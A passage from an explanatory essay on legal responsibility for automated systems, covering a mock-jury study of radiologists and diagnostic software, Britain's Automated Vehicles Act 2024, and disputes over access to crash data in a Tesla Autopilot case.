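The radiologist made the same mistake in every version, but participants judged it more harshly when the software had been right. Agreeing with software that was also wrong did little or nothing to protect the radiologist. When participants learned how often the software raised false alarms, the share siding with the patient fell to about half in the brain-bleed case but changed little in the cancer case.

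The participants read a summary and did not deliberate, so real verdicts may differ. If the pattern holds, a radiologist who fears a lawsuit has a reason to act on every flag the software raises, including the many false ones. Hospitals would then get less of the independent judgement they employ radiologists to provide. Courts could reduce this pressure by letting jurors hear the software's error rates.

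### Britain's Automated Vehicles Act

Legislators can also settle in advance who answers for the driving. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 does this for cars that the government has authorised as self-driving, which must be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. For cars that need somebody in the driving seat, the scheme works as follows:

1. Each authorised car has a company behind it, such as the manufacturer, that is responsible for how it drives. The Act calls this the authorised self-driving entity.
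2. While the self-driving feature is on, the person in the seat is a "user-in-charge". This person generally has immunity from prosecution for the way the car drives, for example if it speeds or runs a red light.
3. If the car needs the person to drive, it issues a transition demand. The immunity lasts through a set period for taking over.
4. When that period ends, the person has a driver's legal duties again, whether or not he or she has taken the controls.

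The user-in-charge must still be fit to drive and remains responsible for matters such as insurance. The regulator can fine the company, require changes or withdraw the authorisation. It is a crime for the company to give false safety information or withhold information the regulator needs. The misconduct in the Boeing case was similar. A separate 2018 law makes the car's insurer compensate victims first and then recover the money from whoever was at fault, so an injured person does not have to sue a manufacturer.

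This is a good answer to the crumple zone problem for cars that really drive themselves, because it makes whoever controls the car responsible. It is weaker at the handover, where someone who sleeps through a transition demand becomes legally responsible for a car they are not controlling. The Act reduces this danger by requiring the car to deal safely with a failure to take over, and punishment can deter people from deliberately sleeping. A driver who responds in time but does not yet understand the traffic is a harder case.

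The immunity does not cover partial driving automation. A driver using BlueCruise or Tesla's supervised system keeps the full duties of a driver throughout, and these are the systems in which people most often have more responsibility than practical control. The Act helps these drivers indirectly by making it an offence to market a car in a way that could mislead people into thinking it drives itself. The government plans to bring the full scheme into force in the second half of 2027, so no court has yet tested the immunity.

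### Access to the recorded data

A rule that assigns responsibility to whoever was driving works only if someone can establish whether the person or the automation was in control. The manufacturer often holds the best evidence of this, and it may also be a defendant.

In the Key Largo case, the car uploaded a "collision snapshot", including what its cameras had detected, to Tesla's servers within moments of the crash, then marked its own copy for deletion. Thadani and Siddiqui report in *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash* that a police investigator took the car's computers to a Tesla service centre, where a technician told him the data was corrupted. For years Tesla said it did not have the snapshot. In 2024 a hacker working for the plaintiffs found it in a copy of the car's memory, along with confirmation that Tesla had received it. A Tesla engineer testified that somebody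 had probably deleted Tesla's copy.

Tesla's lawyer called the company "clumsy" but denied that it had hidden anything. Judge Bloom found insufficient evidence of intent, though she made Tesla pay the cost of recovering the data. A person familiar with the company's thinking told the reporters that the dispute probably had a significant effect on the verdict. The jury's award may therefore reflect its view of how Tesla handled the evidence as well as of Autopilot.

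Each side thought the snapshot helped its case. It showed the car detecting the parked vehicle about 170 feet away and a pedestrian at about 116 feet. Tesla argued that an attentive driver would have had time to react, and the plaintiffs argued that the car should have warned McGee. At 62 mph, those distances correspond to 1.9 and 1.3 seconds, which neither side could have calculated without the snapshot. A warning at that point would probably have come too late for a man reaching for his phone, since the average takeover in experiments takes 2.7 seconds. The missing warning therefore matters less than the plaintiffs suggested, and the other safeguards matter more because they would have had to work earlier.

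Data can also clear a manufacturer, as the accelerator data did in Texas. But the hacker told the reporters that Tesla has since tightened its controls and that he could not extract the same data from a car today. Victims should be able to get this data without a hacker's help.

UN Regulation 157 requires Level 3 cars to record when the automation switches on or off and when it asks the driver to take over. Under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, a court can order a company to disclose relevant evidence. If the company does not, the court presumes that the product was defective unless the company proves otherwise. This gives manufacturers a strong reason to keep their records. For partial automation, a fair finding also requires the driver-monitoring data and a record of the alerts, because a record that the system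 was on does not show whether the car was warning the driver or counted a glance at a phone as attention to the road.
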